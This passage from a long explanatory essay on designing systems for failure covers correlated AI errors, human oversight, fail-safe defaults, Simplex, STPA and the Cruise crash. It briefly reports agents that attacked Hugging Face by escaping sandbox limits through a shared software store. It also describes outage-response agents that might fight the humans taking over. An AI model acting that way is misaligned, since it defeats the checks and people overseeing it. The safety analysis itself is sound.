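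Some designers assume independence anyway. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that if five agents each err 5 percent of the time, a vote among them would be wrong only 0.11 percent of the time. They also analyse correlated errors, but the 0.11 percent figure assumes there are none, which they justify by running each agent with a different random seed. If all five shared a fifth of their errors, the vote would be wrong at least 1 percent of the time. Different seeds do little to prevent shared errors in at least some tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities and found a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.1 independent ones.

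Some pairs of models are less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 questions, while the errors of eight weaker models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.90. A company that plans to combine models therefore has to measure how correlated their errors are on the work it wants them to do.

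The combined reliability of several safeguards is also hard to measure. Showing with 95 percent confidence that three checkers together miss no more than 1 fault in 8,000 would take a test on about 24,000 known faults, with none missed by all three. By the same calculation, showing a rate of no more than one failure in a billion hours would take about 340,000 years of operation without a failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at that level of reliability, experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

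### Are some accidents inevitable?

A common cause of failure makes a safeguard less useful than it looks, but Perrow argued that safeguards also cause accidents, because each one adds parts and connections to a system that already has too many. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he called the industry's new training and improved equipment "all useful, if minor, steps", but doubted that more of them could prevent every such accident.

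Safeguards have contributed to real failures. In 1966, a metal plate came loose at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The builders had added the plate late in construction as a safety measure. The automatic device that trapped gas at Moerdijk and the confirmations that held up Waymo's cars were also safeguards.

An invented example shows how this could limit the number of safeguards worth adding. Suppose a plant without safeguards would have ten accidents a decade, and each safeguard would stop 90 percent of those but cause half an accident a decade by interacting with the rest of the plant.

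| Safeguards | Original accidents left | Accidents that safeguards cause | Total per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.51 |

The first safeguard makes the plant much safer, but the third makes it more dangerous. The lowest achievable total is 1.1, so with these numbers adding safeguards can't bring accidents to zero. Nobody has measured the figures in the third column for a real plant, and most of the dispute about Perrow's theory is in effect about how large they are and whether good management can reduce them.

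Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley thought organisations could run complex, dangerous systems safely. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other organisations that do dangerous work every day with very few serious accidents, which researchers named high-reliability organisations. They found constant training, several people watching the same operation, and a willingness to set rank aside in an emergency. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck can stop a landing. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who also studied these organisations, emphasised a culture in which people expect trouble and talk about small errors.

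Patel and colleagues cite this research in support of voting among AI agents. But the people on a carrier's deck stand in different places and have different jobs, so they are likely to notice different problems. Five copies of a model reading the same text don't have that advantage.

Perrow's supporters replied that these organisations were not the kind of system he meant. A pilot who cannot land can usually go around and try again, and a controller can hold aircraft on the ground, so there is more slack than in a reactor. That defence has some force, but it relies heavily on where a system is placed on Perrow's chart, which has no units.

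Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. On the night of October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off the sabotage alarm. Linked alarms rang at other bases, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault sounded the signal to launch instead. Pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors were getting ready to take off when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

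The alarm network was a safeguard, but its connections carried a false alarm from one base to another and made it worse. Sagan had expected his evidence to count against Perrow, since no American nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, but he concluded that it favoured him. Believers in high reliability can point to that same record, and to the officer in the car, as proof that people caught the errors in time. The two sides disagree about whether a near miss counts as a success or a warning.

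The sociologist Andrew Hopkins challenged Perrow's main example in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), attributing the accident to management failures, above all the failure to pass on information. Eighteen months earlier, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also lost feedwater and had a relief valve stick open. According to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, events at the two plants were almost identical for the first 20 minutes. Then an operator in Ohio realised what was happening. Devanney's *TMI Lessons* recounts that the warning from Davis-Besse never reached the operators in Pennsylvania, and that their employer later sued the regulator for $4 billion for not passing it on.

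Hopkins makes a good case that people could have prevented this accident. They could not necessarily prevent all such accidents, because a warning is only available if the same combination of faults has already occurred somewhere without disaster. The Ohio reactor was also running at about 9 percent of full power, which gave its operators more time to think, a condition Perrow would call looser coupling.

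Case histories can support either side, so a comparison of many plants should be more informative. In 2001, Frederick Wolf devised measures of complexity and coupling for American oil refineries and compared them with records of accidental chemical releases. The more complex refineries had more releases. Perrow's theory predicts this, but complex refineries also have more pumps and pipes that can leak, so they would have more releases even if faults never interacted. A stronger test would count only the releases in which several small faults combined.

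Critics have also charged that no evidence could refute Perrow's theory. It predicts that accidents will happen in certain systems but not when, so a plant with a clean record doesn't disprove it. If an accident does happen and investigators find a large, avoidable mistake, Perrow does not count it as a normal accident. He excluded Chernobyl for this reason. The charge is fair against the claim that accidents are inevitable, but weaker against the claim Wolf tested, that complex and tightly coupled systems have more accidents than others, because the refineries Wolf studied could have shown the reverse. That claim is also more useful to designers, who want to know how much risk another connection adds.

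### People as the backup

In most automated systems the last safeguard is a person. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problems with this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which is usually the hardest part. The operator gets little practice at controlling the process by hand, but has to do it when something has gone wrong. The operator must also watch a machine that rarely fails, and Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can watch a screen on which little happens for only about half an hour before losing attention.

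Better automation makes human reviewers less likely to catch errors. Suppose a person approves 200 of an AI system's actions each working day, and one action in 1,000 is wrong. An error comes up about every five working days. If developers make the system ten times as reliable, an error comes up about every 50 working days, and the person is less likely to be looking for it. If the share of errors caught then drops from 90 to 50 percent, the rate of errors that get through only halves, from 1 in 10,000 actions to 1 in 20,000.

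Those figures are made up, but doctors' skills do seem to fade. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of the examinations they performed without it. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall.

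A person and an AI together may also do worse than the better of the two alone. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT found that this was true on average across 106 experiments in a 2024 analysis. Pairing helped when the person alone was more accurate than the AI and hurt when the AI was more accurate, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times. Companies usually introduce automation when they think it is better than people, which is when a human check looks least reliable.

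Taking over at short notice is harder still. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues analysed 129 studies and found that drivers in automated cars needed 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 75 metres in that time. Most of these drivers were responding to a signal to take over, but the automation gives no signal when it hasn't detected a problem.

Some errors can't be detected from a system's output alone. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bibliography entry, which reads the same whether or not the cited work exists. A hundred careful readers would do no better than one, because only a search of the literature can settle the question. AI monitors that all read the same log have the same problem. Li and colleagues also mention a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that included an invented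 quotation from a court judgment. The error came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

Li and colleagues also work out how far apart checks can be. If each step is right with probability 0.95, and the steps between checks must have at least an even chance of containing no error, checks can be at most 13 steps apart. At a reliability of 0.999, they can be 692 steps apart. More reliable agents therefore need fewer checks, which saves work but again gives the reviewer less practice.

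Hochstein worries about what AI agents will do before they call for help if they are the first to respond to an outage. Boris Tane, a software engineer whose company builds such tools, wants agents to page a human only if they get stuck, with the evidence already organized. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases. But agents need permission to change the system in order to repair it, and one day they will face an outage they do not understand and make it worse. The people who take over will then have to work out the original fault, what the agents changed, and why, and may even have to fight agents that are still trying to help.

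Bainbridge's irony was that automation leaves the hardest problems to the human operator. In Hochstein's version, an AI agent has also altered the evidence before the operator takes over. People make failures worse too, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut the flow of emergency water, but their colleagues usually have some idea of what they would have tried. Hochstein thinks that agents' attempted fixes will become harder to predict as agents become more capable. Nobody knows how often agents would make a problem worse, or how many outages they would end before any customer noticed.

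### When does another safeguard help?

A new safeguard helps most when its weaknesses differ from those of the existing ones, and coming from a different company is poor evidence that they do. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of Google's Gemini models with one another. The errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to the six-model panel therefore doubled its effective number of independent models, although the small ones were right only about two thirds of the time. Accuracy matters as well as independence, however, and the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5 percent of pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for three leading models alone.

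Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently without testing every pair on every task. They measured how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's, which reveals shared patterns of writing. Among 38 models, the least similar pairs shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the models' text showed no such relationship with shared errors. The link between writing patterns and shared errors was fairly weak, though it ran in the same direction on all ten sets of questions, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

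Changing the method of checking may do more to prevent shared errors than changing the model. *Theoria* (2026) compared a checker that examines an argument one step at a time with two that judge it as a whole. On 15 problems, at least one of the three checkers made an error, but all three were wrong on only two of those problems. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate each programming task into a precise specification twice. When both translations were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 10.1 percent of the time if they were written in the same formal language and 5.7 percent if they were written in two different ones. On another set of tasks the drop was smaller, from 25.2 to 21.9 percent.

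Operators also need to know whether a safeguard is working. A backup that breaks silently stays broken until somebody tests it, which on average takes half the time between tests. If a standby pump breaks once in ten years and staff test it once a year, it is out of order about 5 percent of the time. With monthly tests, the figure is 0.4 percent. But staff may leave a valve shut after a test, so a pump that continuously reports its state is better than one that needs frequent testing. Staff can test an AI reviewer by planting known errors in the work it checks and counting how many it catches. Doing the same with human reviewers would also give them some of the practice that Bainbridge said they lose.

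A safeguard should add few connections to the system it protects. A reviewer that can only read an agent's work might miss a fault, but it can't delete a database itself. If it can also edit the work, restart servers or message other agents, it may catch more faults, but it can also cause accidents that would be impossible without it.

Knight and Leveson describe a railway system near Gothenburg, Sweden, that kept this connection simple. Two separately written programs controlled the signals, and if they disagreed, the signals turned red, so nobody had to decide which program was right. A signal could wrongly turn green only if both programs made the same mistake, and any other error just delayed passengers. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that shared mistakes would happen more often than the designers hoped.

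## How is a system designed so that it stays safe when a part fails?

Designers need to know whether a system has a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm, and whether it can reach it after a part fails. The railway signals near Gothenburg could turn red whenever their two programs disagreed, because a stopped train is usually safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. In both cases, designers aim for graceful failure, which keeps harm small and recovery possible, whatever the cause.

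### Stopping, doing less and carrying on

A lift is designed to stop when its power fails. Springs push its brake closed and only an electric current holds it open, so the brake closes when the current is lost, even if no sensor or program detects the failure. The passengers may be stuck for an hour, but they are rarely in danger.

A website should usually keep running with fewer functions when a part fails. If the program that recommends books breaks, an online bookshop can show every visitor the same bestsellers and keep taking orders. Shutting down would also be safe, but the shop would lose sales needlessly.

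An aircraft has no safe state until it lands, so it has to keep nearly all its functions working in flight. The Boeing 777 has three main flight computers with three processing channels each, and it can still fly normally after losing some of them. Such backups are heavy and expensive, and they can still fail together if they share a weakness.

The safe response to a failure can also change with circumstances. The reactor at Three Mile Island stopped fission within seconds but still needed cooling to be safe. A driverless car can stop safely at the kerb, but not in a junction with an ambulance behind it. Handing control to a person may also be unsafe. Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a guide for designers, gives the example of a navigation app that stops giving directions to a driver in an unfamiliar area during rush hour.

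### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company's AI agent handles 10,000 invoices a day. It refers 1 percent of them, or 100, to staff, who can review 150 a day. Then the supplier database loses some records, and the agent correctly refers every invoice it cannot match. Referrals rise to 10 percent, or 1,000 a day, so a backlog grows by 850 invoices a day.

The harm depends on what the system does with invoices awaiting review. If it pays any invoice not reviewed within two days, it will soon pay about 850 doubtful invoices a day. If it holds them, suppliers wait longer for their money. Most invoices allow some weeks for payment, so holding one is a safe state until the payment is due.

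The table shows how fast the company uses up that time if staff review invoices in the order they arrive. The last column is based on the assumption that referrals return to 100 a day after a repair, which leaves staff time for 50 more reviews a day.

| Days since the fault began | Invoices waiting | Wait for the newest | Days to clear the backlog after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 | 5.7 days | 17 |
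| 3 | 2,550 | 17 days | 51 |
| 5 | 4,250 | 28 days | 85 |
| 6 | 5,100 | 34 days | 102 |

If suppliers allow 30 days from referral, the company has a little over five days to find the fault before it starts to build up late payments. The first late payment would come more than a month after the fault began, so complaints would come too late to serve as a warning.

Holding the invoices also makes recovery easier. Once engineers have restored the database, the agent can process the waiting invoices again. Only about a tenth of them need a person, so a backlog of 4,250 shrinks to about 425, which staff can clear in nine days instead of 85. If the system had paid the invoices, staff would have to ask suppliers to return any wrong payments.

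### Containing the damage

Other faults could make the agent pay the wrong amount, pay twice or stop referring anything. Engineers can contain a fault in several ways before they know its cause.

| Mechanism | Failure it addresses | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on damage | A faulty part keeps acting | The payment system refuses to pay more than $5 million a day, or more than three times a supplier's usual monthly total |
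| Reversible action | Somebody finds an error after the decision | Payments leave the next morning, and staff can cancel them until then |
| Separate compartments | Trouble spreads through something shared | Five copies of the agent each serve a fifth of the suppliers |
| Time-out | A part neither answers nor reports a fault | The agent waits two seconds for the database, then sets the invoice aside |
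| Circuit breaker | Activity continues although a measured quantity is far outside its normal range | The agent stops after 150 referrals in a day |
| Load shedding | More work arrives than the system can handle | Staff review the invoices due soonest and let the others wait |
| Rollback | A change makes the system worse | Engineers restore yesterday's version of the agent |

A spending limit belongs in the payment system, because an agent can misread or ignore a limit in its instructions. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes separating the limits from the agent in this way for agents that manage cloud servers. The agent can only submit a request with its reasons, and a separate program checks the request against fixed rules, the real state of the system, and those reasons. In the prototype, the rules blocked 93 percent of unsafe requests and the check against the reasons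 blocked the rest, typically adding a delay of 12.4 milliseconds.

He and Yu tested this design on their own benchmark, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it handles requests they did not think of. Their guarantee also assumes that the agent has no other way to change anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found another way, through a software store that their sandboxes shared.

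Compartments have the same weakness if they share a resource. Each of the five copies of the invoice agent normally refers 20 invoices a day. If a fault raises one copy's referrals to 200, the total is 280, which is still more than the staff can handle, so suppliers whose invoices go to the four healthy copies wait too. Reserving 30 reviews a day for each copy confines the delay to the faulty copy, whose queue grows by 170 invoices a day. The other four copies have no queue, but together they leave 40 reviews a day unused, which could have gone to the longest queue.

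A time-out can shorten a delay in one part of a system but overload another. If the database takes a minute to answer and the agent handles one invoice at a time, 10,000 invoices take almost seven days. With a two-second time-out, the agent gets through them in under six hours. But if it refers every invoice that times out to staff, they receive 10,000 referrals in one afternoon. The agent should instead put these invoices in a separate queue and try them again when the database recovers.

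A circuit breaker that stops the agent at 150 referrals in a day is useful against this kind of flood. The average is 100 a day, and chance typically moves that by about ten, so 150 is very unlikely without a fault. If the referral rate rises to 10 percent, the agent stops after about 1,500 invoices, and staff have one day's work instead of a growing backlog. The other 8,500 invoices wait, but few are urgent.

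The day after a repair, however, the agent has 18,500 invoices to process and should refer about 185 of them, which would trip the breaker again. Limiting the proportion of referrals avoids this. If the agent stops when it has referred 3 percent of the last 2,000 invoices, it can catch up normally, and the original fault would still stop it after about 450 invoices. The breaker also needs a lower limit, because an agent that suddenly refers nothing may be paying every fraudulent invoice that arrives, without causing a backlog or complaints from staff.

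Stock exchanges use the same kind of rule. Since 2013, US exchanges have had to stop trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent, except in the last 35 minutes of the day. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. The rules cover every US stock exchange because traders who cannot sell in one market may sell in another. In the flash crash of 2010, the five-second pause applied to E-mini futures, and many individual shares kept falling.

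Software engineers add a way to resume using a failed service gradually. After a run of failures, a program stops calling the service and uses a default answer. Later it sends one trial request and resumes normal use only if that request succeeds. Without such a step, everything that was waiting may retry at once, as Cloudflare's customers did when its login page came back.

Load shedding means dropping some work on purpose to protect the rest. Grid operators cut power to some districts when demand exceeds supply, because otherwise the whole grid might fail. The invoice company can delay a bill that isn't due for three weeks, but it has to set its priorities before a fault occurs. If it always puts the largest invoices first, it will always pay its smallest suppliers last, even though they may need the money most.

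Rollback repairs the agent but doesn't reverse the payments it has already made. It also requires an old version that still works with current data, and someone who knows which change to undo. Anthropic had several overlapping faults in 2025, and fixing any one of them would have left the others in place.

### Cloudflare's "Fail Small" plan

Cloudflare changed much of its network after an outage on November 18, 2025. On December 5, a second outage affected 28 percent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Engineers had changed a security tool to protect customers from a weakness in React, a framework for building websites.

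Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) found that both outages involved new settings released without the safeguards the company used for new software. New software versions went first to Cloudflare's own employees and then to a growing share of customers, and an automatic system could reverse them. New settings skipped all these steps and reached 90 percent of the network's servers within seconds. Cloudflare had treated settings as much less dangerous than software, although a bad setting could do as much damage.

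Cloudflare now releases most changes to its internal settings gradually, according to its *Code Orange* (2026). A tool called Snapstone bundles the new settings, sends them to part of the network, checks for problems and restores the old settings if it finds any. If a machine cannot read a new file, it keeps using the last good one.

Cloudflare also divided some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. One of these services is Workers, which runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's machines. Cloudflare releases changes to Workers to customers with free accounts first. This limits the damage from a bad change, but it also means that free customers test changes before paying customers get them.

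During the outages, Cloudflare's engineers had trouble reaching the tools they needed because access to those tools went through the company's own security products. The company has since built other ways to access 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them on April 7, 2026.

Cloudflare says a file like the one in November would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. The tradeoff is slower protection against new attacks, but Cloudflare judged that its network rarely needs changes to take effect almost instantly.

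### Block or allow?

If Cloudflare's bot detector breaks and no old file is available, the network now lets visitors through unchecked, which engineers call failing open. A check that blocks everything when it breaks fails closed, as Cloudflare's newer software in effect did in November.

The better default depends on how many requests are bad and what each kind of mistake costs. If *p* is the proportion of bad requests, *A* the cost of allowing a bad one and *B* the cost of blocking a good one, failing open is cheaper when

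p × A < (1 − p) × B

For example, suppose 30 percent of a shop's visitors are bots that cost it one cent each, and turning away a real customer costs ten cents. If the shop's bot check fails, letting everyone in (failing open) costs 30 cents per 100 visitors, while blocking everyone (failing closed) costs $7, so the shop should fail open.

Suppose the invoice company has a check that catches fraudulent changes to suppliers' bank details, and the check breaks. The company can make the payments without it (fail open) or hold them (fail closed). If one change in 1,000 is fraudulent and would cost $20,000, failing open costs $20,000 for every 1,000 changes. If delaying an honest payment costs $2 a day, failing closed costs about $2,000 a day for the same number of changes, so the company should hold the payments. The two costs are about equal after ten days, so staff have that long to repair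 the check or telephone the suppliers.

The comparison assumes that *p* stays the same when the check breaks. But an attacker who learns that a broken check lets everyone in has a reason to break it, and then almost every request could be bad. A check that guards against deliberate attack should therefore usually fail closed, even if the comparison favours letting requests through on an ordinary day.

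### Simplex: a simple program in reserve

Holding all payments works for a few days, but some systems need a fallback that can act. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed the Simplex architecture for them. A complex program that nobody can prove safe normally runs the system. If that program is about to put the system in a state it can't recover from, a decision module switches to a simple program that engineers have proved correct.

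Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting as an example. Engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. The fast program can rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, delete or alter any. It has a time limit, and a checker then goes through the list once to see whether the items are in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

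It is easy to check that a list is sorted, but not always possible to tell whether a command to an aircraft is the right one. The decision module therefore rejects only commands that might take the aircraft into a state from which the simple program could not recover. It allows all other commands, good or bad.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. The recoverable states are a smaller set within which the simple controller can keep the system indefinitely. To leave time for the switch, engineers often shrink this set by the furthest the system could move between checks. The simple controller takes over as soon as the system leaves the reduced set.

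A car approaching a wall at 20 metres a second needs 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres, to stop if the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. But the decision module checks only every tenth of a second, and in that time the complex controller might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The car would then be 2 metres closer and going slightly faster, and would need 41.2 metres to stop. The module therefore needs a margin of 3.2 metres and must switch to the simple controller at 43.2 metres. If it checked only once a second, it would have to switch at about 74 metres and would interrupt many safe approaches.

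The decision module can also return control to the complex controller, as it does in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) once the system is safe and stable. In practice, switching back needs a wider safety margin than the first switch, or the two controllers may repeatedly take over from each other.

Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has two sets of control software. The normal one is new and sophisticated. The other is based on the control rules of the older 747, which engineers had used for more than 25 years. The older rules can take over as long as the normal software keeps the aircraft within the range they can handle. A fallback can be even simpler. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a single fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull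 upwards.

For this protection to hold, Sha requires that faults in the complex program cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple program always runs in time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have allowed for. But both programs often run on the same computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if a fault in the operating system crashes the simple program or the decision module, safety is no longer guaranteed.

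Finding the recoverable states of a complicated machine is also hard. The switch comes too late if engineers set the boundary too wide, but if they set it too narrow, the simple controller runs most of the time and the complex one is wasted. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes several ways to address this. Some designs calculate the boundary in advance. Others check each planned series of commands as the system runs, and use a stored safe plan if the check takes too long.

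The invoice company can build a modest version. Its simple program pays an invoice only if the amount matches both the order and the delivery record to the cent and the money goes to an account the company has paid before. The bank takes each day's payments at 5 p.m., and the simple program needs 20 minutes to prepare them, so a monitor has to decide by 4:40 p.m. whether the agent's list is within its limits on total spending, number of payments and new accounts. If it isn't, the simple program's list goes to the bank instead. Urgent routine bills get paid even if the agent has stopped, while invoices that need judgement wait.

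This protects the company's money within the limits it has set, but it doesn't cover everything else the agent does. Engineers can use equations of motion to work out which states an aircraft can recover from. They have no such equations for an agent that writes to suppliers, and no simple program can take back an email. For actions like that, the company has to rely on delays, permissions or a person's approval before the agent acts.

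### Looking for unsafe interactions beforehand

All these safeguards depend on someone identifying the right limits. Leveson's method for finding them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), applies her view of safety as a control problem to systems that have not yet failed. Engineers have used it in aviation and, more recently, for AI.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a method in which analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as stolen money or an unpaid supplier going bankrupt. They then list hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions. One hazard is that the company has paid somebody it doesn't owe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that reversing a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the company must not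 pay anybody it doesn't owe.

Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. The agent controls payments and gets information about them from the bank and the supplier database. Staff control the agent through approvals and learn about it from the cases it refers to them. A manager controls the staff by setting targets and sees only how many invoices they have cleared. For each command in the diagram, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe.

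| How a command can be unsafe | The command "pay this invoice" | Possible constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent holds an invoice past its due date | Staff get an alert five days before the date |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The agent pays a bill that a person has already paid by hand | The payment system rejects a second payment for one order |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before anybody has confirmed new bank details | The payment system holds money for any unconfirmed account |
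| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps paying a monthly fee after the contract has ended | Permission to pay ends with the contract |

Finally, the analysts ask what could cause each unsafe command. This step can reveal interactions that testing the agent and the staff separately would miss. For example, a supplier whose invoice is on hold may send it again. The agent flags the copy as a possible duplicate and refers it to staff too, so a larger backlog leads to more referrals. After ten days of the original fault, 8,500 invoices are waiting. If suppliers resend 5 percent of these each day, staff receive another 425 referrals a day, nearly three times the number they can review. Attaching each copy to the original invoice, instead of adding it to the queue, prevents these extra referrals.

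The manager's target could create a worse loop. Under pressure to reduce the backlog, staff approve invoices in batches without reading them. If the company uses these approvals to train the agent, it will learn to accept similar invoices and refer fewer of them. The backlog shrinks, which looks like an improvement, but the company pays more and more bad invoices. The agent, the staff and the manager have each done what the company rewarded them for. A constraint that keeps batch approvals out of the training data would break the loop.

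*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) combines STPA with labels that follow data through a system. The analysis identifies dangerous flows of information, and the labels are used to block them regardless of the model's output. For the invoice agent, any text from a supplier's document could carry the label "untrusted", and the payment system could reject bank account numbers from untrusted text. A forged invoice with a new account number would then fail even if the agent accepted it. Honest suppliers would also need another way to change their account details, such as a telephone call.

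Language models can help with the analysis, but they add another system that can fail. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), researchers applied STPA to their own AI tool for STPA. The hazards they found included model calls that left no record, a tampered system description that steered the results, and a report that was emailed with known errors still in it.

STPA has no step for checking that the analysis is complete. It produces a list of possible hazards without probabilities, so the company has to decide which to deal with first. Some of the resulting constraints are too broad to test. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* requires safeguards to match or exceed an AI model's abilities at all times, which is a sensible aim, but nobody can fully measure those abilities. An engineer can test a narrower constraint in an afternoon, such as a rule that a payment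 system must reject a second payment for the same order.

### When the fallback does the harm

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. She was crossing against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of the taxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from reports that Cruise commissioned.

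| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead; braking at this moment would have avoided her |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software classes the impact as one from the side |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
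| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the taxi is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software notices a slipping wheel and begins to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph as it pulled over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over is often sensible, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another collision. But according to the recall notice posted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

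Cruise's engineering consultants found no hardware or software failure. In STPA terms, "pull over" was an unsafe command because the software gave it when it would do harm. The cause was false information about where the pedestrian was, and a mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. Koopman concludes that designers have to consider functions that are inadequate for a situation as well as parts that break.

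A different fallback limited the pedestrian's injuries. The taxi's software had a rule for slowing down when a wheel spins unexpectedly, and her legs had caused a wheel to spin. The rule did not depend on any information about her. Without it, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Koopman argues, including in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), that the Cruise car should have waited briefly for remote staff before it moved. City officials had complained for months that Cruise cars blocked streets and emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this pressure encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. Two years after the accident, Waymo's cars blocked streets while they waited for remote staff at junctions where the traffic lights were out.

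The two companies' experiences don't conflict if different problems can have different defaults. After a crash that may have involved a person, moving the car can do permanent harm within a second, while waiting a minute usually does little harm. A design can require a car to stop after a possible collision with a person and still limit how long it waits for help in other situations, such as at a dark junction. The collision rule also needs exceptions, for instance if the car has stopped on a railway crossing or is on fire.

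A fallback may run for the first time in conditions that its designers never tested, when the sensors are least reliable. Cruise had little experience of such crashes. According to the law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, this was the first in which one of its driverless cars had injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles. The pedestrian was so close to the taxi that the car's body hid much of her from its laser sensors. A camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not recognise what they were. The taxi could have stayed still without locating her, but it had to locate her to pull over safely.

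## How well does designing for failure work when it is measured?

Cruise did not learn that its pull-over rule could make a car drag an injured pedestrian until it happened. Engineers can find some weaknesses earlier through fault injection, which means breaking parts on purpose and measuring what still works. Software engineers often call this chaos engineering. Netflix popularized it with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random. Hochstein, who doubts that AI agents should be the first to respond to outages, co-wrote a 2016 paper on chaos engineering.

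A fault-injection test runs the same task with and without a fault. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that changes one response an AI agent receives and keeps the rest the same, then repeats the same fault after a developer tries a fix. If a system completes 80 percent of its tasks normally and 60 percent with the fault, it has kept three quarters of its performance. Because the experimenter causes the fault, the test does not measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

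### Teams with one bad member

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran an early test on teams of language models in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent faulty in each of six teams, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by replacing about a fifth of the lines in its messages with wrong ones. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

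Performance fell by 5.51 in teams with a hierarchy, 10.54 in flat teams, whose members talk as equals, and 23.72 in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. The paper's abstract gives these figures as percentages, but every task is scored from 0 to 100 and they appear to be points. For example, a loss of 5.51 points from a score of 60 is a loss of about 9 percent.

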